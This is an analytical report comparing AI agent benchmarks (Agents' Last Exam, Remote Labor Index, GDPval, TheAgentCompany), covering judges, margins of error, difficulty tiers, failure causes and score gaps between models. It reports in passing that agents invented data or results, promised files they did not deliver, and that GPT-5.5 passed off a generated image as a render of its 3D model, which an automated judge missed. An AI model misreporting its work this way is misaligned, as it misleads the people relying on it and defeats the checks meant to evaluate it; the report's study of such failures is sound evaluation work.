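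To build the judge, Bennett and colleagues labeled 1,407 graded criteria by hand and kept 354 of them for testing. The new judge was much better at detecting hedged answers, and more accurate than the average of three human graders. But its false-negative rate, presumably the share of correct answers it marks wrong, rose from 5.3% to 8.0%.

That increase could substantially affect Pass@1, the measure Bennett and colleagues use to rank agents on the new leaderboard. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* defines it as the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. If the judge's errors were independent, a flawless answer to a task with four criteria, which is about average, would pass 0.92⁴ = 72% of the time with the new judge and 0.947⁴ = 80% with the old one.

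If grading errors were independent, a flawless agent with a 72% chance of passing each attempt would pass the same task four times in a row only about 26% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so on 56.3% of tasks, so the errors are probably not independent, or are rarer on ordinary answers than in the test sample. Still, when one grading mistake can fail a whole task, even a small error rate on each criterion can wrongly fail many tasks. The same applies to any full-pass rate, including ALE's.

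After the revision, Claude Fable 5.1 stayed first, with 68.6%, but the rankings of other models changed. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score because the judge was stricter, even though their instructions included a warning. Scores still rose overall, which Bennett and colleagues attribute to clearer tasks.

The new tasks also depend more on whether an agent looks for missing details. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails and other messages in 93.1% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 15%. Mercor has published enough to show that an agent's scores on the old and new versions are not comparable, since the tasks, the judge or the instructions may account for any difference.

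### What changed in ALE v1.1

No comparable account exists for ALE v1.1. Snorkel AI's page gives the number of tasks and the general policy of releasing a new public set about every six months, adding private tasks and retiring old ones. It doesn't specify which tasks changed or whether the graders were revised.

The new edition has 122 public tasks. Berkeley RDI counts 152 in the first edition, while Snorkel AI's archived page gives 147. The two editions share at least some tasks, including the KiCad circuit board task and one that requires extracting figures from a company's annual report.

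Several agents appear on both leaderboards in the same harness, and their results moved in different directions.

| Agent | First edition: full-pass rate (mean score) | v1.1: full-pass rate (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% (63.2) | 43.4% (71.6) |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% (59.3) | 42.6% (73.1) |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 28.3% (51.6) | 35.2% (63.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% (53.6) | 30.3% (48.4) |

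Three of the four gained between five and nine points on the full-pass rate, which is consistent with easier tasks or more forgiving graders. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing, and its mean score fell by five points. Sol's reasoning setting was extra high in the first edition and maximum in v1.1, but more reasoning should normally help. Sol was ahead of Kimi K3 in the first edition but is behind it in v1.1.

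Without an account of the changes, readers can't tell how much of this comes from the tasks, the graders or the way the agents ran. The top full-pass rate on v1.1 has since risen from 45.9% to 47.5%, with GPT-6.2 Astra now in first place. Comparing that with the first edition's top score of 38.2% would overstate the progress, because Opus 5.5 gained more than half of the difference just by moving to the new edition. Snorkel AI links to the v1.1 tasks on GitHub, so somebody could compare the two editions task by task and publish a list of the changes.

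## How difficult the tasks are and how difficulty was set

If an agent fully passes 24% of a benchmark's tasks, we need to know how hard the tasks are to judge how capable it is. Two of the four teams collected figures on how long their tasks take a person, which is one way to gauge difficulty.

### Hours of human work

For GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the professionals who did the work reported how long it took them.

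| Benchmark | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | 5 hours | 9.5 hours | 100 hours |
| GDPval, full set | 4 hours | 8.6 hours | 605 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 450 hours |
| Agents' Last Exam | Not reported | Not reported | "Hours-Weeks" |
| TheAgentCompany | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A few very long jobs pull the means far above the medians. The median Remote Labor Index project takes a little over twice as long as the median public GDPval task. The ratio of the means is either three or more than four, because Patwardhan and colleagues report two means for the same 220 GDPval tasks. They give 9.5 hours in their summary of the tasks and 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis, and don't explain the difference.

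All of these hours are people's estimates. GDPval's reviewers corrected times that looked wrong, but some may still be too high or too low. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues have times for 84% of the projects, and they used the midpoint when a freelancer gave a range. They also looked at 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found a similar average time, so the projects seem to be about as long as normal paid work on the platform.

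Longer tasks seem harder for agents, at least within GDPval. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as the tasks got longer. But hours also reflect the amount of work, and a long job can be easy. Agents also don't always struggle with the same tasks as people. On TheAgentCompany, Xu and colleagues found that agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks, although people generally need more training for software engineering.

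Sun and colleagues give only a range for the length of ALE tasks, "Hours-Weeks", compared with "Hours-Days" for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The ALE range probably describes the contributors' original projects, and the task that engineers make from a project can be much smaller. One ALE task is to choose between two annotations on each of nine chest X-rays, which a radiologist could presumably do in a morning. "Hours-Days" also understates the range for the other two benchmarks. At 40 hours a week, GDPval's longest task takes about 15 weeks and the Remote Labor Index's longest project about 11. A typical ALE task may well take longer than a typical freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has published the figures to show this.

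### No human scores for ALE or TheAgentCompany

There are no published human scores for ALE or TheAgentCompany. Xu and colleagues wanted to include them in TheAgentCompany but lacked the resources. Every ALE task comes with an expert's answer that a committee has checked, but Sun and colleagues don't report having a second expert attempt the tasks from their descriptions and grading the results.

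The expert's answer shows that the task is possible, but not how often a competent professional would get full marks from the same grader. A second expert might round a figure differently, or forget the screenshot that the music task requires and score zero. If professionals fully passed 95% of ALE's tasks, an agent at 24% would pass about a quarter as many as they do. If professionals passed only 60%, the agent would pass two fifths as many. Without the professionals' pass rate, nobody knows what score an agent as good as a professional should get, and it could be well below 100%.

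GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly avoid this problem, since graders compare each agent's work with something a person produced. Even so, the human score is partly set by definition, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects for the Remote Labor Index on which the freelancer's work would satisfy a client. The freelancers therefore succeed every time. A different freelancer, given the same brief and no chance to ask questions, would probably fail some of the projects.

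### ALE's three tiers

Sun and colleagues divide ALE's public tasks into three tiers so that research teams with small budgets can choose to run only some of them. The last two columns give the results for Codex with GPT-5.5, the best agent at launch.

| Tier | Tasks | What it contains | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that current agents can partly complete | 38.1% | 64.7 |
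| Full-Spectrum | 55 | One task for each subdomain | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest work, on which most agents fully pass nothing | 0% | 11.2 |

The tiers' task counts add up to 160, but the public set has 152 tasks, so some tasks belong to more than one tier. The overall full-pass rate counts each task once.

Only two of the three tiers describe difficulty. Tasks in the third, Full-Spectrum, could be easy or hard. That tier exists to cover every field, so it is the best of the three for judging an agent's breadth.

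Sun and colleagues describe the Last-Exam tier partly by how agents did on it, and they give no exact rule for assigning tasks to it. If tasks were put in the tier partly because agents failed them, that selection partly explains those agents' near-zero scores.

Suppose four equally good agents try 100 equally hard tasks, and each has a 20% chance of passing any one of them. All four will fail the same 41 or so tasks by chance (0.8⁴ = 0.41). If someone then labels those tasks "the hardest", the four agents will have a score of 0% on them. A fifth agent of the same ability would score about 20% on them and look much better than the other four.

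The real effect must be smaller than this, because ALE's tasks do differ in difficulty. The tier includes laying out a circuit board and calculating how silicon absorbs light, which would look hard to anyone. But agents that weren't used to sort the tasks have a slight advantage, so some of the later gains on this tier may not reflect better agents.

### How the other teams selected for difficulty

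The Remote Labor Index is also selective, though in a way that is less likely to guarantee low scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded some categories of work that AI already handled well, but they didn't remove individual projects from the remaining categories because a model had solved them. An agent's score of 2.5% therefore measures how well it does the kinds of work in those categories.

GDPval screened out tasks that looked too quick, then asked experts to rate the difficulty of the rest. The public tasks averaged 3.3 out of 5, so experts thought them moderately hard for people in their own occupation. That level is probably appropriate for a sample of ordinary professional work.

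TheAgentCompany's tasks are probably the easiest of the four, since automatic grading kept them fairly simple, though Xu and colleagues added some traps to the administrative and human resources tasks that they thought could catch people as well as agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24.0% on TheAgentCompany's fairly simple office tasks is therefore a very different result from GPT-5.5's 24.0% on ALE, where a quarter of the tasks come from a tier that most agents can't pass at all.

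### One task in 38

Early headlines about ALE often gave a figure of 2.6%. Sun and colleagues described it in an abstract as the average full-pass rate of mainstream agents (well-known harnesses paired with leading models) on the hardest tier. One task out of 38 is 2.6%, so the figure sounds as though a typical agent passed one task.

The average in the current results table is lower, at about 0.7%, because four of the mainstream agents passed one task each and the others passed none. In these results, 2.6% is the best score on the tier.

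The difference between 2.6% and 0.7% matters less than it seems, because both figures depend on a few passes. Codex with GPT-5.5 came first overall but passed no tasks on this tier, while the same model in Droid came seventh and passed one. That one pass doesn't show that Droid is better at very hard work, since even an agent that passes 5% of such tasks on average would fail all 38 about one time in seven (0.95³⁸ = 0.14).

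The mean score is more informative here. The mainstream agents averaged between 0 and 12.8 out of 100 on the Last-Exam tier, so some made a little progress on tasks they could not finish.

### Margins of error

The same problem affects the headline scores to a lesser degree. A benchmark is a sample of the work somebody could have included, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a score that is a simple share of tasks, the usual 95% margin is roughly

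margin = 1.96 × √(share passed × share failed ÷ number of tasks).

For a result of 24.0% on 152 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 152) = 0.068, or about seven percentage points. The result is consistent with a true rate from about 17% to 31%. This margin is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample and ALE's are not.

| Benchmark | Best result at launch | Rough 95% range |
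|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 24.0% of 175 tasks | 18% to 30% |
| GDPval | 47.6% of comparisons on 220 tasks | 41% to 54% at the widest |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% of 230 projects | 1% to 6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% of 152 tasks | 17% to 31% |

GDPval's margin of error is somewhere between about two percentage points, if the nine comparisons per task are independent, and nearly seven, if they always agree. ALE's later edition has only 122 public tasks, so its margins are wider, at almost nine points for an agent that passes about half.

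Grading errors add to the uncertainty, particularly when successes are rare. For the Remote Labor Index, two members of Mazeika's team regraded one deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no success that the evaluators had missed. With a sample of 50, the true rate of missed successes could still be as high as 5.8%, which is more than twice the best agent's automation rate.

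These margins matter most when one agent is said to lead another. In ALE's launch results, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks (36.5) and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% (33.5), a lead of 2 points, or three tasks. The counts include half tasks because some results average repeated runs. If the two agents had taken separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9.5 points, nearly five times the lead.

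The agents took the same tasks, however, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Only tasks that exactly one agent passed help to separate them, and two equally good agents should split those about evenly. Suppose each agent had run once, and Codex had passed three tasks that Claude Code failed, while Claude Code had passed none that Codex failed. That is the most favorable pattern for Codex that a three-task lead allows, but equally good agents would still split three such tasks three to none, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time by chance. The reported lead is therefore too small to show which agent is better.

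For larger gaps, comparing two agents task by task could show whether the lead is likely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol later passed 30.6% of the public set, ten more tasks than GPT-5.5. If Sol had passed 15 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed and failed five that GPT-5.5 passed, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If those numbers were 30 and 20, also a ten-task lead, the figure would be about 20%. Sun and colleagues publish charts with each launch agent's score on every task, so anyone can make this comparison for the agents in their paper.

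Running the same agent again also gives slightly different results. Sun and colleagues ran some agents three times, and the standard deviation of the mean score within a tier was usually between one and three points. Repeating runs reduces this error, but not the error that comes from having a limited number of tasks.

### Why the public set is harder

ALE's scores would probably be higher if agents took all of its tasks. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool, including the private tasks, and it passed a larger share than on the public set alone. They explain that the public set contains the entire Last-Exam tier, while the private tasks are more often Near-Term. The 38 Last-Exam tasks make up a quarter of the public set but only about 3% of the 1,167 finished tasks.

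The hardest tier, Last-Exam, lowers the full-pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 32% to 24%. Codex passed none of the tasks in that tier, so all of its 36.5 passes came from the other 114 tasks.

Sun and colleagues also compared Opus 4.7's pass rates in each field on the public set and the full pool, and found a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly. They conclude that the public set "faithfully reflects full-pool difficulty across domains". This is right about which fields are harder but could mislead readers about how hard they are. If an agent scored 10%, 20% and 30% in three fields on the public set, and 25%, 35% and 45% on the full pool, the correlation would be 1 even though every public score was 15 points too low.

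The correlation comes from one agent, so it also can't show whether two agents would rank in the same order on the public set and the full pool. The full pool includes the public tasks, so the two sets of rates would agree to some extent anyway. The figure does support using the public set to see where Opus 4.7 is relatively strong or weak.

GDPval's public tasks are also a little harder than its full set, with a median time of five hours against four and an average difficulty rating of 3.3 against 3.2. The Remote Labor Index takes its scores from private projects and TheAgentCompany publishes all of its tasks, so no such gap affects either benchmark's scores.

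Developers can also train on public tasks, on purpose or by accident, a problem that grows with time. This is one reason ALE's team periodically replaces its public set. At launch, the public set understated how well agents could do on the full pool. If later agents have trained on the public tasks, the public set could start to overstate their performance. Repeating the full-pool run with a newer agent could show whether the gap has narrowed.

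### Why agents fail on ALE

Sun and colleagues studied the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. For each failed task, OpenAI's Codex read the agent's logs and wrote a structured report on the failure, citing evidence from the files. GPT-4o then sorted the reports into categories. The shares below exclude runs ended by time or computing limits.

| Type of failure | Share | What it includes |
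|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%), stopping early or leaving out deliverables (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Missing domain knowledge (25%), invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%), bugs (8%), trouble with graphical programs (4%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude from these figures that "the dominant bottleneck is domain knowledge rather than execution capability", because failures of approach and understanding add up to 78%. But they define an approach failure as one in which the agent understood the field and chose the wrong plan. Only 25% of the failures are classed as missing domain knowledge, about as many as the 27% in which the agent stopped early, left out a deliverable or used the wrong format.

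Choosing the right method is arguably part of knowing a profession, so one could defend the conclusion by counting every wrong strategy as missing knowledge, which would raise the share to 55%. But the wrong-strategy category also includes breaking a rule stated in the task, and an agent needs no special training to follow written instructions.

The chest X-ray task shows that the categories can be hard to tell apart. The agent submitted all three required files, with a decision for each of the nine cases, but it seems to have examined only a few of the images closely. For the others it relied on annotation coordinates and rules of thumb, and it scored 33 out of 100. The agent may have lacked medical knowledge, or it may have cut corners on a tedious job. GPT-4o was told to attribute a mistake to missing knowledge if a domain expert would have avoided it. That test doesn't separate the two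 explanations here, because a radiologist would have looked at all nine X-rays, but so would a careful person with no medical training.

The shares are best treated as approximate, because Codex worked from a shorter log instead of the full transcript to keep costs down, and Sun and colleagues report no human check of the labels. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code fully passed only 13.2% of the public tasks, and a better agent might fail for different reasons.

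How to improve an agent depends on why it fails. A firm could give a manual or worked examples to an agent that lacks specialist knowledge, but an agent that skips exporting a file needs a much simpler fix, such as a harness that checks the output folder before the agent stops.

### Why agents fail on the other benchmarks

Mazeika and colleagues used evaluators' comments from about 400 evaluations of agents from 2025 to identify problems in the deliverables. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a deliverable can have several problems. Some drawings were childlike and made of basic shapes, and some houses changed appearance from one 3D view to the next.

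The 35.7% figure for incomplete work isn't directly comparable with the 17% of ALE failures in which the agent stopped early or left something out. They are shares of different totals, deliverables and failures respectively. The 17% is also meant to describe a cause, whereas incomplete work is a symptom that can have several causes. An agent might hand in half a video because it gave up or because it didn't know how to make the rest.

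Mazeika and colleagues suspect that many failures happened because agents could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. The agent in ALE's animation task may have had a similar problem. The video of the singer lasted about 13.6 seconds, but the agent submitted an animation of about four seconds. Comparing the lengths of the two files would have revealed the error.

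Xu and colleagues describe typical failures on TheAgentCompany but don't count them. In one task, the agent appropriately asked a simulated colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as complete without contacting Chen.

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons GDPval graders gave for preferring the professional's work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't provide, or ignored the data they had been given. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, which is consistent with the black squares and untidy slides that a longer prompt later reduced.

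A loss on GDPval is often much milder than a failure on the other benchmarks. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for work that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, were for work that was usable but not as good as the professional's. An employer might accept such work if it arrived quickly, but could not use a corrupted file.

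## Why the same agent scores differently on each benchmark

By November 2026, two of Anthropic's models had similar scores on ALE but very different scores on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 43.4% of the tasks in ALE v1.1, the later edition, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% of the freelance projects and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, almost twice as many, which could not have been predicted from their ALE scores alone.

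### The same models side by side

This table includes only models with scores on at least two of the benchmarks. Blank cells mean that the sources give no score.

| Model | Harness on ALE | ALE, first edition | ALE v1.1 | Remote Labor Index | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 26.6% | | 6.3% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 27.0% | | 8.3% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 25.7% | | 15.8% | |
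| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | | 17.9% | 1767 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 34.2% | 42.6% | 20.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 38.2% | 43.4% | 21.3% | 1866 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | | 46.9% | 41.3% | 1830 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Code | | 43.4% | | 1856 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | | 45.9% | | 1733 |

The ALE columns give full-pass rates from Snorkel AI's leaderboards. The two editions have different tasks, so their scores belong in separate columns.

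The Remote Labor Index scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026). The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with some additions. The other four scores come from a results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), which doesn't name the harness. Some sources, such as the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of only about one project.

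The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* (2026), which uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but scores them differently. Artificial Analysis runs every model in Stirrup, its own harness. Judges then compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, with a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Brand and Burnham describe an earlier version that excluded the professionals' work from the comparisons, so the ratings did not measure how often a model matched a professional.

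Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 36 points, which under the usual Elo formula means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 55% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the two are roughly equal.

Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 5 was rated 1861 on version 2 (*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, 2026) and is rated 1730 on version 2.1. Fable 5's June rating of 1932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is higher than any on the November list, but the scale has changed since June.

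Neither OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's launch announcement, nor Anthropic's table includes the original GDPval or TheAgentCompany. Others may still be running both benchmarks, but the newest TheAgentCompany result in Xu and colleagues' paper is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than every model in Anthropic's table. For the original GDPval, the best available comparison is GPT-5.2, which had won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons by February 2026 and completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, though at a lower reasoning setting.

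Snorkel AI prints a double dagger beside Fable 5.2's ALE score and a dagger beside Qwen 4's 46.7%, without explaining either mark. Every other v1.1 score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 122, but Fable 5.2's falls between 57 tasks (46.7%) and 58 (47.5%). Perhaps it averages several runs or leaves out some tasks. If it leaves out tasks, it isn't strictly comparable with the other scores.

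### How far the scores have moved

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025 and about 4% in February 2026. It reached 15.8% with Fable 5 in July and 41.3% with Fable 5.2 in November.

Top scores on ALE's first edition also rose quickly, including on its hardest tier. The table compares the best agent at launch with the best on the archived leaderboard.

| Tier | Codex with GPT-5.5, at launch | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 |
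|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 0% | 15.8% |
| All public tasks | 24.0% | 38.2% |

The 15.8% is six of 38 tasks. Some of that rise might have happened without better models, because agents' failures at launch helped determine which tasks went into the tier. GPT-5.5's score also rose, from 24.0% at launch to 26.6% on the archived leaderboard, so about 2.6 of the 14.2 points in the bottom row don't come from a newer model.

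GPT-5.5 scored 26.6% on ALE and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, more than a fourfold difference. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and 21.3%, less than a twofold difference. Fable 5.2's scores on ALE v1.1 and the Remote Labor Index are nearly equal. A good explanation therefore has to account for a gap that was large in the spring of 2026 and had almost closed for one model by November.

### Different models, different measures

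Part of the gap between ALE and the Remote Labor Index comes from comparing different models. ALE's best score at launch was nearly ten times the index's, but ALE came out eight months later, when newer models were available. GPT-5.5's score on ALE is about four times its score on the index, and the model's age can't explain that difference.

Comparing different measures can widen the gap further. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's mean score on ALE, 59.3%, rather than its full-pass rate of 34.2%. The mean score is 38.5 points higher than Astra's Remote Labor Index result. Partial credit accounts for 25.1 of those points, and the other 13.4 need another explanation.

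Counting ties as successes doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 scores much higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, because both benchmarks do so. Ties made up 21 of GPT-5.2's 71 points on GDPval. If they all became losses, it would still score 50% there, compared with 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

### What a different judge can do

The Center for AI Safety has direct evidence of how much the grader affects scores. Its researchers built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens the AI's and the human's deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They set its threshold so that it passed about as much of the work from four earlier agents as human evaluators had (3.3%). They then used it to grade work from two newer models.

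| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's score nearly tripled when only the grader changed. A bathroom design shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center thinks automated judges miss such problems because they, like the agents they grade, are poor at operating the software.

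Changing the grader could therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-5.5's scores on ALE and the Remote Labor Index. But people grade both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-5.2 got 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the popular explanation that programs are strict and people are lenient doesn't fit. The two groups of graders apply different standards, but they also grade different kinds of work, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which difference matters more. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators could help settle this by grading a sample of ALE deliverables.

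The automated judge was much better at ranking the models than at estimating their success rates. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. GDPval-AA only ranks models, so this is mildly reassuring about it if its judges are also language models, as the single judge in the earlier version was.

GDPval-AA and ALE still give different results for some models. Gemini 4 Carbon passed three more ALE v1.1 tasks than Opus 5.5, which is too few to separate them. But its GDPval-AA rating is 133 points lower, which implies that judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 68% of the time. The judges may be rewarding clear writing or a tidy layout, which most of ALE's grading programs don't check. The harness may be another reason, because Gemini ran in ALE-Claw on ALE and in Stirrup on GDPval-AA.

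### Longer jobs

If agents fail because jobs are long, benchmarks with longer tasks should have lower scores. Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks in February 2026.

| Benchmark | Average time for a person | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

The Remote Labor Index fits the prediction, but APEX-Agents does not. The top score on APEX-Agents was less than half of GDPval's, even though its tasks are the shortest. APEX-Agents is also graded differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

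The Center for AI Safety better tested the effect of project length by comparing projects within a single benchmark. It grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they took the freelancer and calculated each model's success rate in every group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

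Patwardhan and colleagues found the opposite on GDPval, where models did worse on longer tasks. Both findings could be right. A longer research task usually has more steps that depend on one another, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Brand and Burnham suspect that multimedia projects take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details. A 30-hour project may be no harder than a 10-hour one for an agent that can produce those details with a script. There is some doubt, because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 15 projects, which is very few to divide into groups.

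Length therefore doesn't explain much of the gap between ALE and the Remote Labor Index. ALE's five-hour limit is also an unlikely cause, since few of the runs at launch reached it.

### Harness, budget and effort

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents far more resources than they had when the Remote Labor Index launched.

| | At launch | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Finished products, OpenHands or a custom desktop | Claude Code or Codex, with desktop control |
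| Time limit | One hour by default on the desktop | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking | Left to the agent | A second agent criticizes the work |

The launch budget figure comes from *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a leaderboard page run by Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs. The July set-up also has more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor for jobs such as rendering. The critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises the work until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center says the critic improved results because agents tend to overrate their own work.

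GPT-5.5 ran in Codex on both benchmarks and had more time and a critic on the Remote Labor Index, so a poor set-up can't explain why it did so much worse there than on ALE. The available software may have held it back. As Brand and Burnham point out, Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents on the Remote Labor Index's Linux desktop have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. ALE installs the program each task requires, on Windows if necessary.

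The new set-up probably explains some of the rise since launch, but it's hard to say how much because no published scores show the same model in both the old and new set-ups. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the team had already extended the time limit and installed more software before testing it. Those two changes weren't enough on their own for a model of that generation to score well, but the result doesn't measure the critic's effect.

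Settings can also change ALE scores substantially. Sun and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8% of the public tasks, while Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard gives the same pair 27.0%. The leaderboard run cost about $4,000 and the earlier one about $1,900, so the model probably did more reasoning in the leaderboard run. Opus 4.8's ALE score is about twice its Remote Labor Index score if we use the 15.8% figure, and more than three times if we use the 27.0% figure.

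GPT-5.6 Luna is a more extreme case, passing 30.3% of the first edition's tasks in Codex but only 5.7% of those in v1.1, where Snorkel AI lists its reasoning as "Off". The new tasks are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because Sol, a larger model in the same family, scored about 30% on both editions.

### Visual and audio work

The scores track the kind of work in each benchmark more closely than task length or harness. Brand and Burnham describe the Remote Labor Index as mostly multimedia and GDPval as mostly research and writing. They attribute the low Remote Labor Index scores partly to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. ALE's mix of work is somewhere in between. Only 11 of the 122 tasks in v1.1 (9%) are in visual media, although some of the 16 engineering tasks also involve drawings or 3D models. Another 31 are in health or the life sciences.

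Agents score lowest on the Remote Labor Index, and scores rose faster there than on ALE between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. Both results would be expected if weak visual skills were holding agents back and those skills improved between the two models.

ALE's results offer some support for this. The archived leaderboard has separate results for what appears to be ALE-CLI, the 105 tasks that don't need a desktop, so it is possible to calculate how newer agents did on the other 47.

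| Agent | 105 tasks that don't need a desktop | Other 47 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 27% | 26% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 34% | 47% |

From GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5, the full-pass rate rose by seven points on the first group and by 21 on the second. That suggests much of the recent progress came on tasks that need a desktop or Windows. This is indirect evidence about visual skill, since a Windows program may have nothing to do with design. The sample of 47 tasks is also small.

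Agents' early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in a few types of work. Scale Labs lists sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos and advertisements, reports, and data retrieval. An agent can make most of these in one go with a generator or a script. Agents usually failed projects that needed careful editing or had to follow a long specification.

The Center for AI Safety uses three projects to show what had changed by July:

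- A client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's 3D model was much better than those from earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.
- A tree-care company needed a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. Newer models produced smoother movement that matched the sound better.
- A homeowner supplied a scanned plan, photos and measurements, and asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a new bathroom. The plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed, with Fable 5's the best of the three.

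All three projects are visual, and the work clearly improved. However, the Center says that none of Fable 5's three deliverables would be acceptable as finished work, so they don't count toward its 15.8%. The Center doesn't give success rates by project type, which would help show whether 3D and video work account for the rise.

Being able to read images is evidently not enough to do well on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra completed only half as many projects as Fable 5.2, although Anthropic reports similar scores for the two on Chartography, a test of reading charts (71.0% for Astra and 73.4% for Fable). If visual skill explains the difference, it must be skill in making something a client would accept, which is harder to test.

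### Fable 5.2's jump

Fable 5.2 is the most useful case because its gain over Opus 5.5 is so uneven. It is 20 points ahead on the Remote Labor Index, 3.5 points ahead on ALE v1.1 and slightly behind on GDPval-AA. The two are close on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, where Fable 5.2 is rated 1785 and Opus 5.5 is rated 1800. If Fable 5.2 were better at professional work in general, it should have had a clearer lead on the other three benchmarks.

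Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is its best model for designing objects and can make 3D worlds, animations and videos with sound by writing code. Anthropic's results table is consistent with that. Among the tests with results for both models, Fable 5.2's largest relative gain over Opus 5.5 is on the Remote Labor Index. The next largest is on a robotics simulation (64.9% against 39.4%), which presumably also requires good spatial reasoning.

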